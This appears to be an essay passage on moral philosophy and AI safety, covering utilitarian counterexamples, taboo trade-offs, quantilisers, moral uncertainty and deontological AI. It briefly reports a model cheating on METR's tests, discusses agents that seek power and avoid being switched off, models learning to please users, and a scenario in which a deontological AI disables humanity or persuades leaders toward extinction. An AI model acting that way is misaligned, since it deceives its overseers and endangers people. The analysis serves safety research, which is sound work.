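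In most of the standard examples against utilitarianism, someone deliberately harms an innocent person to benefit others, as when a surgeon kills a patient for organs or a sheriff frames an innocent man to prevent a riot. The same bias would explain why all these acts seem wrong, but so would the fact that they are wrong, if they are. Having many such examples doesn't help us tell which explanation is correct.

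Rules of thumb may distort people's reactions to principles as well. Williamson's examples include the assumption that small changes don't matter. If a woman in London takes a step, we assume she is still in London, which is nearly always right, but enough steps will take her out of the city. The spectrum argument may appeal to us partly because we make the same assumption when we agree, at each stage, that a tiny reduction in pain could not make a great moral difference.

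The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2017, called the counterexamples to utilitarianism "devastating". Several readers replied that every other moral theory has them too, though one limited this claim to theories clear enough for anyone to know what they imply. A vague theory can avoid counterexamples by never giving a definite answer, so having few of them is impressive only if the theory's implications are clear enough to test.

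### Options that nobody should consider

Arguments about reliability depend on the assumption that the intuition and the calculation are rival answers to the same question. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that some acts should be ruled out without any calculation. Her example in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), the article that introduced the term "consequentialism", was arranging for a court to execute an innocent person. She did not want to argue with anyone who thought in advance that this might be right, because such a person "shows a corrupt mind". She was gentler towards people who were tempted in an actual emergency.

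Two years earlier, Anscombe had opposed Oxford's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Truman's defenders said that the bombs had saved lives overall because an invasion of Japan would have killed more people. Anscombe replied that killing innocent people as a means to an end is murder. She also blamed the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender for making an invasion seem necessary. Allied leaders who weighed the bombs against an invasion were treating that demand as fixed, although they could have changed it.

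Anscombe made a similar point in 1958 about an imaginary government that must execute an innocent man or face nuclear war. She said that people who invent such cases assume there are only two options, but nobody can tell in advance what else a real situation will offer. This is a good reason to distrust a short list of options, but it doesn't help when there really are only two. In that case she relies on the prohibition itself, and calling doubters corrupt gives them no reason to accept it.

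Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, often agreed with the result of a calculation but objected to the way people reached it. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he imagines that a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots the other one. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept. The choice would be obvious if only the number of deaths mattered, but Williams denies that it is, because it also matters to Jim whether he or the captain does the killing.

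In Williams's other example, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, could take a job developing them. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will get the job and work faster. A utilitarian would tell him to accept. Williams objects that George has built his life around commitments such as his opposition to these weapons, and that a theory that requires him to drop it whenever other people's actions change which choice has the best outcome treats him as a mere means of producing results. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the unity between a person's convictions and actions.

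Williams also thought some choices are so monstrous that having a ready answer is a fault. A utilitarian can always compare two outcomes, even a massacre of seven million people and a massacre of seven million and one. Williams believed that anyone who finds this an ordinary subject for moral reasoning has failed to grasp what they are considering, and that a decent person might find such a choice unthinkable.

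That is a persuasive description of how a person should feel about a massacre, but it is less persuasive as advice to someone who can prevent one of the deaths, since the additional victim loses as much as any other. A utilitarian could share Williams's horror and still save that person. Williams's objection is strongest against someone who does the sum without feeling horror, or who enjoys inventing such sums.

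### Taboo trade-offs

Experiments show that people condemn others for thinking about certain comparisons. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for weighing something sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money, and "tragic trade-off" for a choice between two sacred things. In a study published in 2000, he and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy. In one version, the alternative was to spend the money on the hospital's other needs, and in another, it was to save a second child who needed a transplant.

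The participants also read either that the administrator found the decision easy and made it quickly, or that he found it hard and took a long time. They thought better of him for agonising when he had to choose between two children, but worse of him for it when he had to choose between Johnny and money for the hospital, even if he finally saved Johnny. People who had read about a taboo trade-off were also more willing to help with a campaign for organ donation, as if thinking about the decision had left them needing to make amends.

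Yudkowsky suggests a reason that may explain these reactions, which is that refusing absolutely to trade life for money makes a person seem trustworthy, while stating a price sounds like preparing to betray someone. He also thinks people prefer rules without exceptions because exceptions are easy to abuse. If the law allowed torture in any circumstances, he says, the government would "drive a truck through that loophole". These are sensible reasons for keeping some rules unconditional, and they concern consequences that a calculation could include.

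He denies that we can learn anything about value itself from the refusals, since people who say that no amount of money is worth a life will still drive an extra mile to save $10. But these people, like Norcross's drivers on their way to the pharmacy, are accepting a slight risk to themselves, which is different from selling someone else's life.

### When refusing to compare costs lives

Tetlock's administrator had to choose between saving Johnny and whatever else the hospital would have bought with the $1 million, perhaps nurses or equipment that would save several other patients. His critics saw a choice between a child and money. If the researchers had named two of the other patients, the same decision would have become a tragic trade-off, and the participants might have praised the administrator for taking his time. Their outrage protected Johnny because he was the only patient with a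 name.

The strongest reply to people who refuse to put a value on lives is that they still have to approve budgets, and some patients will live or die as a result. Refusing to compare leaves those decisions to habit, political pressure or whichever patient appears on television. Yudkowsky adds that even thinking about a value takes time that could go to something else, so anything worth thinking about must be worth trading against other things.

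The reply works well for budgets, where nobody has to kill anyone and every option leaves some people without help. It works less well against Anscombe, who rules out particular acts, such as executing the innocent, but lets people compare the rest. A hospital can refuse to kill patients for their organs and still work out which treatments save the most lives. The scarcity of time also does not show that a large enough benefit would justify any act, since a person can spend very little time thinking about murder and still never commit one.

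But following an absolute prohibition can also lead to deaths. If Jim refuses the captain's offer, nineteen people die whom he could have saved. Jim may be right that it matters that the captain, not he, murders them, but he would still have to explain to the villagers why this should matter more than their lives. Williams, who invented the case, thought Jim should probably accept.

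## Using numbers without letting them decide everything

A hospital that ranks treatments by the number of lives they save, but refuses to kill patients for their organs, uses calculation within limits. Philosophers and AI researchers have developed more precise versions of this compromise, each of which prevents some disasters but also rules out some good results.

### Rules for a mind that cannot trust itself

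Yudkowsky qualified his own slogan within a year. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, a post from October 2008, he suggests that evolution shaped people to seize power for their own benefit while sincerely believing they are doing it for everyone's. If so, a person's belief that the world would be better off with them in charge is poor evidence that it would be. He calls this running on corrupted hardware. His remedy is to forbid what the corrupted mind tends to do, such as cheating to gain power or murdering people, even when the common good seems to require it.

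Calculation can support such a rule. Suppose that cheating to gain power would help everyone in 10 of every 1,000 cases in which somebody considers it, and that people recognise 95% of these cases but wrongly see the same benefit in 10% of the other 990. Then people are wrongly convinced in 99 cases and rightly convinced in only nine or ten. It is better for everyone to keep the rule unless a success does over ten times as much good as a mistake does harm. Keeping it means losing the benefit in the few cases where breaking it would have helped. Yudkowsky accepts this loss, and compares it to passing up a chance to steal a loaf of bread when the theft would have helped the thief more than it harmed the merchant.

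He also drafts an answer to philosophers who ask about pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others. A human could say that nobody with corrupted hardware can be as certain of the facts as the example requires. But he considers this a dodge, because real life can force similar choices on people. Every legal system, for example, accepts that it will jail some innocent people to jail the guilty.

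Yudkowsky does not extend the rules to machines. He would not be alarmed if a well-designed AI with accurate estimates decided to sacrifice one person to save five. In his view, the tendency to be corrupted by power is a biological adaptation that such an AI would not have. He adds that minds that overestimated the harm their own actions did to others would need the opposite rule, since they might otherwise refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

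This exemption is easy to apply too widely. Power over other people is useful for almost any goal, so a machine might seek it without inheriting a desire for it. Training can also produce errors that favour the model, as when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests. Yudkowsky exempts an AI whose estimates are accurate and whose values are good, but nobody yet knows how to confirm that a machine meets either condition.

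When FTX collapsed in November 2022, a widely read post on the Effective Altruism Forum condemned fraud in the service of effective altruism and linked to Yudkowsky's essay. His rules forbid fraud, but they would not stop anyone from accepting Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing bet on the Earth, because they restrict the means people may use and not the risks they may take.

### Hare's two levels

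One reader replied that the British philosopher R. M. Hare and others had already discussed this idea, with angels in place of AIs. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare imagines an archangel who knows everything, thinks instantly and has no selfish bias, and so can work out the best act in every case. The archangel's opposite is a "prole", who has human weaknesses to an extreme degree and has to follow simple rules learned from other people. Hare thought everyone falls somewhere between the two.

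Under his theory, two-level utilitarianism, people should think in both ways at different times. At the critical level, in calm moments, they imitate the archangel and choose the rules and habits of feeling that will do the most good if people actually adopt them. At the intuitive level, which covers most of daily life, they follow those rules without calculating and feel guilty if they break one. They return to critical thinking when two rules conflict or a situation is very unusual.

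This gives utilitarians an answer to the case of a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save several others. Hare can say that a good upbringing should make surgeons recoil from the idea, because in practice such killings would have dreadful results and a surgeon could not reliably identify an exception. On this view, the recoil is valuable but isn't evidence against utilitarianism, because it developed for ordinary life. A surgeon with the right character would still refuse in the rare case where killing the patient would be best, and the people who needed the organs would die.

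### How a useful rule can be argued away

If a rule matters only because of its results, it is hard to see why anyone should keep it when breaking it would do more good. In 1956 the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, himself a utilitarian, called keeping a rule in such cases "rule worship". But a rule that allows an exception whenever breaking it would do more good leads to the same choices as calculating every time.

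Yudkowsky can reply that people observe only their own belief that breaking a rule would be better, and in the example above that belief is right about one time in eleven. This reply also suggests how to make exceptions safely. If someone who is just as accurate and has nothing to gain reviews each case independently, about nine of the correct beliefs survive, along with ten of the mistaken ones. After a second independent review, nearly nine correct beliefs remain and only one mistaken one. Requiring both reviews before anyone acts would keep most of the benefit of breaking the original rule and prevent nearly all the harm.

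The reply has more trouble with enormous stakes. Someone who believes that acting would do a thousand times as much good if they are right as harm if they are wrong can accept that they are probably wrong and still calculate that they should act. One answer is that the estimate of a thousand comes from the same untrustworthy mind, which will produce large estimates whenever it needs them. That is a good reason to discount the estimate, but it gives no way to work out by how much. To withstand this argument, a rule has to forbid the calculation itself, and its defenders have to accept that it will sometimes forbid saving a great many people.

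Bernard Williams had a different objection to Hare. A person who sincerely values honesty does not see it as a device for producing good results, but Hare asks them to see it that way when they think at the critical level. Williams doubted that one person could hold both attitudes. Many people seem to manage something similar, since parents who know that evolution explains their love for their children do not love them less. But a person under pressure to lie has a motive to switch to the critical level, and Hare's theory relies on that person to judge whether the situation is unusual enough to justify switching.

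### Whom people trust

Rules also make a person predictable, which other people value. In 2016 the psychologists Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett published five experiments in "Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments". Participants learned how other people had responded to dilemmas such as the footbridge. They rated those who refused to sacrifice the man as more moral and trustworthy, and entrusted them with more money in a game in which any sum handed over grows and the recipient decides how much to give back.

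The participants cared about more than whether someone obeyed a rule. They put more trust in a person who had approved of the sacrifice if that person had found the decision difficult. When the potential victim had said that he wanted to live or was willing to die, they preferred people who respected his wish, even if this meant killing him.

These experiments measured whom people trust, not whether that trust is deserved. The distinction matters less to a two-level utilitarian, because losing other people's cooperation is a bad result whether or not the distrust is deserved. Not all utilitarian beliefs reduce trust, either. In a 2021 study of nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries, Everett and colleagues found that people had less trust in leaders who would sacrifice some people for the greater good, but more trust in leaders who wanted to help everyone equally.

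Myers and Everett (2025) asked whether the same applies to artificial moral advisers, AI systems designed to help people make ethical decisions. In four studies with 2,604 participants, people trusted these advisers less than human ones, and trusted both kinds less when the advice was utilitarian. They also expected an AI to give utilitarian advice. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with the AI more in future than with a human adviser.

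A company that wants people to trust its AI therefore has a commercial reason to make its advice sound less utilitarian, whether or not this makes the advice better. Training on users' approval would encourage this too. A model could learn to express reluctance about sacrificing people because users like it, just as models learn to agree with users.

### Why "good enough" is a weak safeguard

Designers can limit how hard a machine searches for the best option instead of changing the rules it follows. In the 1950s, the American economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A machine told to save at least 400 people, rather than as many as possible, would seem to have no reason to do anything extreme.

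But satisficing only sets a minimum. If locking everyone indoors saves the most lives, it also saves at least 400, so the instruction permits it. If a machine stops at the first adequate plan, its safety depends on the order in which it considers plans. The easiest way for it to get an adequate result may also be to build a second machine that maximises. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, describes this objection as obvious. Satisficing also has a moral drawback, since someone who only has to save 400 people has no reason to save another.

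### The quantiliser

The MIRI article announced the quantiliser, a design proposed by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. It starts with a base distribution, a list of possible actions with a probability for each, such as the probability that a person in the same position would take it. The machine ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps those at the top until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its original probability. When *q* is 1, it imitates the person. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions on the list.

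The safety guarantee takes only a few steps to prove. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantiliser chooses it. The actions it keeps have a total probability of *q*, so their probabilities have to be divided by *q* to add up to 1. Ignoring ties at the cut-off:

*Q*(*a*) = *P*(*a*) ÷ *q* if *a* is in the best fraction, and 0 if it is not.

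No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. Adding up all the harmful actions gives:

*Q*(harm) ≤ *P*(harm) ÷ *q*

If *q* is 0.01 and ordinary behaviour leads to disaster one time in a million, the quantiliser causes a disaster at most one time in 10,000. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous action scores high enough to be among those it chooses from. The same argument limits the average amount of any harm that the score leaves out. Taylor also proved that no method with the same limit achieves a higher expected score. If no action may become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour, the best policy is the quantiliser's, which gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

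MIRI gives the example of a machine that has to reduce cancer rates. It could do so by spreading another fatal disease, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. Medical researchers practically never do this, so a quantiliser based on their behaviour would be unlikely to do it either.

Developers already use a method with a similar limit, best-of-*n* sampling. It can't make any answer more than *n* times as likely as before, because the answer has to appear among the *n* samples to be chosen. This fits the finding that a crude measure can be useful when the search is narrow.

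### Choosing the fraction

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantiliser to someone who picks an apple at random from a large heap that contains a rotten one. The person will probably get a sound apple without anyone checking each one. But the article warns that lowering *q* will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the method fails, perhaps suddenly.

The earlier example of plans with loopholes shows how this can happen. Suppose a quantiliser has to choose among a million of those plans, all equally ordinary, and exactly 100 contain loopholes that inflate their scores:

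| *q* | Chance of choosing a loophole | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.64 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 3.06 |
| 0.0002 | 50% | 1.98 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0 |

The last row is no better than maximising. With *q* at 0.01, the quantiliser gets most of the available benefit and chooses a loophole only once in 100 attempts. The best value of *q* in the table is 0.001, but a designer who lowered it to 0.0001 would lose all the benefit, even though the average score keeps rising as *q* falls. If the loopholes were dangerous rather than useless, even 0.01 might be too low.

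### When ordinary actions are unsafe

The guarantee limits risk only relative to the base distribution. If one ordinary action in 1,000 leads to disaster, a quantiliser with *q* at 0.01 may cause one up to 10% of the time. If one in 100 does, the limit reaches 100% and offers no protection. Cross and colleagues, who suggest quantilisers as one way forward, describe a railway junction where a machine wrongly rates a crash as the best of four outcomes. If the machine starts by treating all four as equally likely and picks at random from the top half, it crashes the trains half the time. If it starts from the behaviour of railway staff, who hardly ever cause a crash, the same faulty ratings do little damage.

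Human behaviour may also be safe only on a human scale. One trader selling shares does not crash the market, but a million copies of a machine all selling at once might, even though each sale is ordinary under the base distribution.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee in two ways. A machine that runs a one-in-10,000 risk 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. And if it quantilises each step of a plan separately, the limits on how much more likely it can make each action multiply. With *q* at 0.1, quantilising one step can make an action ten times as likely, and quantilising six can make a particular sequence a million times as likely. Quantilising over whole plans avoids the second problem but requires estimating how likely a person would be to carry out each plan.

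Researchers also disagree about whether a quantiliser would remain a quantiliser. MIRI argues that it will not hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds other agents. The answer again depends on the base distribution. Programmers routinely write software that searches for the best solution, so writing a maximiser would not be very unlikely for a machine that imitates them.

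Random choice doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to gain power either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, when people can direct agents towards many different goals, most of those goals lead the agents to keep their options open, for example by avoiding being switched off. The results cover quantilisers as well as maximisers. But these quantilisers start by treating all available outcomes as equally likely, so they lack the protection that Taylor hoped to get from human behaviour.

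### Quantilisers in practice

Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee holds even if what the score leaves out can do unlimited harm, provided it can do only limited good. If it can also do unlimited good, people's ordinary behaviour may be acceptable only because great hidden benefits cancel great hidden harms, and a quantiliser might discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. In that case, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Methods that add an action's score to its similarity to human behaviour and then choose the single best action have no such guarantee even when hidden benefits are limited, because all the hidden harm may lie in that one action.

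Carey then tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. A car had to cross a hill but scored points for being far to the right. A one-legged robot had to hop forward but scored points for leaning forward. A pinball player scored the usual points, but it could collect them indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilisers learned by imitating the best-scoring fraction of human attempts.

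Systems trained only to maximise the score exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilisers beat them by the true measure each time. The quantilisers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with *q* at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Theory guaranteed their performance only in pinball, and they did not do best there. The guarantee assumes that the machine samples exactly from the right distribution, but these systems had only a few hundred or a few thousand attempts to learn from.

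Seven years later, nobody has a standard way to build a quantiliser. In an exchange about AI systems that avoid risk, on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant calls training one an open problem. The participants discuss an alternative, an AI for which each extra unit of resources is worth less than the one before. Such an AI still maximises expected utility, but has less to gain from a risky attempt to take everything.

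### Calculating with several moral theories

All these methods restrict how a person or machine pursues a given goal. But someone may also be unsure which moral theory is true, and could treat this like any other uncertainty. They would give each theory a probability, multiply it by how strongly the theory supports each option, add up the results for each option, and choose the one with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend it in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for theories whose evaluations of options can be put on a common scale.

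In 2009, Nick Bostrom suggested a different approach, the moral parliament, which he had developed with Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote.

The two methods can disagree about Scanlon's case of Jones, who is trapped in the transmitter room while, say, 100 million people watch the match. Suppose someone gives Scanlon's view an 80% chance of being right and utilitarianism 20%. Suppose also that an hour of Jones's agony is as bad as interrupting the match for a million viewers. If we call that amount one unit, freeing Jones at once costs the viewers 100 units and saves him one, so utilitarianism favours waiting by 99. Scanlon's view favours freeing him, say by 10:

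| | Free Jones at once | Wait for the match to end |
|---|---|---|
| Scanlon's view (80%) | 10 | 0 |
| Utilitarianism (20%) | 0 | 99 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × 99 = 19.8 |
| Votes out of 100 | 80 | 20 |

Maximising expected choiceworthiness leaves Jones in agony, while a simple vote of the parliament frees him. The first result depends on the figure of 10, which comes from neither theory. If the figure for Scanlon's view were 25 instead, the total for freeing Jones would be 20 and he would go free. But adding viewers raises the utilitarian figure without limit and doesn't change Scanlon's. As in Pascal's mugging, large enough stakes would then outweigh a small probability, and even a 1% chance that utilitarianism is true would leave Jones in agony.

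The parliament avoids this because a theory does not gain votes when it assigns higher stakes. But a majority with a trivial preference can then outvote a minority that sees a catastrophe. Bostrom tried to protect minorities by having the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Suppose a long break in the match is due in ten minutes. Waiting until then to free Jones would spare him five sixths of his agony, so Scanlon's delegates might rate it at about 8.3, which is better for them than an 80% chance of 10. The utilitarians prefer waiting to every other option, so both sides would agree to it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would also select this compromise. The methods differ most when there are few options and nobody can trade a concession on one issue for support on another. Bostrom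 did not fully specify the bargaining rules, and different rules can produce different decisions.

### Prohibitions that become goals

An old way to restrict calculation is to forbid certain acts whatever their results. D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI could follow a standard deontological theory and still threaten human survival, even though such prohibitions seem a natural safeguard.

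His main example begins with moderate deontology, which allows a harmful act only if its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure. If causing pain counts as harming and causing pleasure counts as benefiting, having a child is wrong unless a typical life contains dramatically more good than bad. If a life contains 80 units of good and 20 of bad, and harms count ten times as much as benefits, the total is 80 − 200 = −120, and having the child is forbidden. The view that people should not have children is called anti-natalism, and the philosopher David Benatar defends it with the stronger claim that most lives are very bad.

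A related argument, by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, extends the worry to nearly everything people do. Even a trip to the shops can change when other people conceive children, and therefore which children are born. Those children and their descendants will suffer and cause suffering. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, the safest course is to do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill don't recommend this; they present it as a problem for deontologists.

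An AI that accepted anti-natalism might merely refuse to help people have children, or switch itself off. D'Alessandro replies that people would probably replace an AI that refused its instructions, and that some deontologists think we should prevent our own future wrongs. Suppose such an AI expects people to use it to settle other galaxies and create 10^23 new beings. If it wants to commit as few wrongs as possible over its lifetime, disabling the roughly 10^10 people now alive looks like an easy choice. An AI forbidden to do wrong even to prevent its own later wrongs could still try to persuade a few powerful leaders that humanity should die out.

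The first of these scenarios arises only if the AI treats a prohibition as a quantity to minimise. It then repeats the second and fourth steps of the procedure, adding up wrong acts instead of lives and choosing the option with the lowest total. A prohibition that only limits what the AI may do now, like those in Anthropic's constitution, does not lead to this scenario. It would still permit the campaign of persuasion unless it also covered manipulation, and D'Alessandro doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between manipulation and very skilful argument.

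His example also depends on an AI that is extremely confident in one theory. As he points out, most people would conclude that something was wrong with their favourite theory if it recommended extinction, but nobody can count on an AI to do the same. Giving the AI several theories and a moral parliament would make a single argument less dangerous, provided most of the theories opposed extinction.

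Other kinds of deontology have different weaknesses. The philosopher John Taurek denied that the number of victims matters in itself. Some people who agree with him would choose which of two groups to save by a lottery weighted by group size. If an AI had to choose between human extinction and the death of half the population, such a lottery would give extinction a one-in-three chance.

Weakening the rule would help the theory avoid anti-natalism. If harms counted only twice as much as benefits, the life in the example would score 80 − 40 = 40, and having the child would be permissible. But D'Alessandro observes that the closer the two weights are, the more the theory resembles consequentialism.

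Designers also cannot just add a list of absolute prohibitions to their preferred theory. Small risks cause the same problem for prohibitions as for lexical priority, and a ban on risks above some level gives no guidance when every option exceeds that level. If an AI had to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction, both would be forbidden, and it would also need some way of comparing numbers of deaths to pick the lesser disaster.
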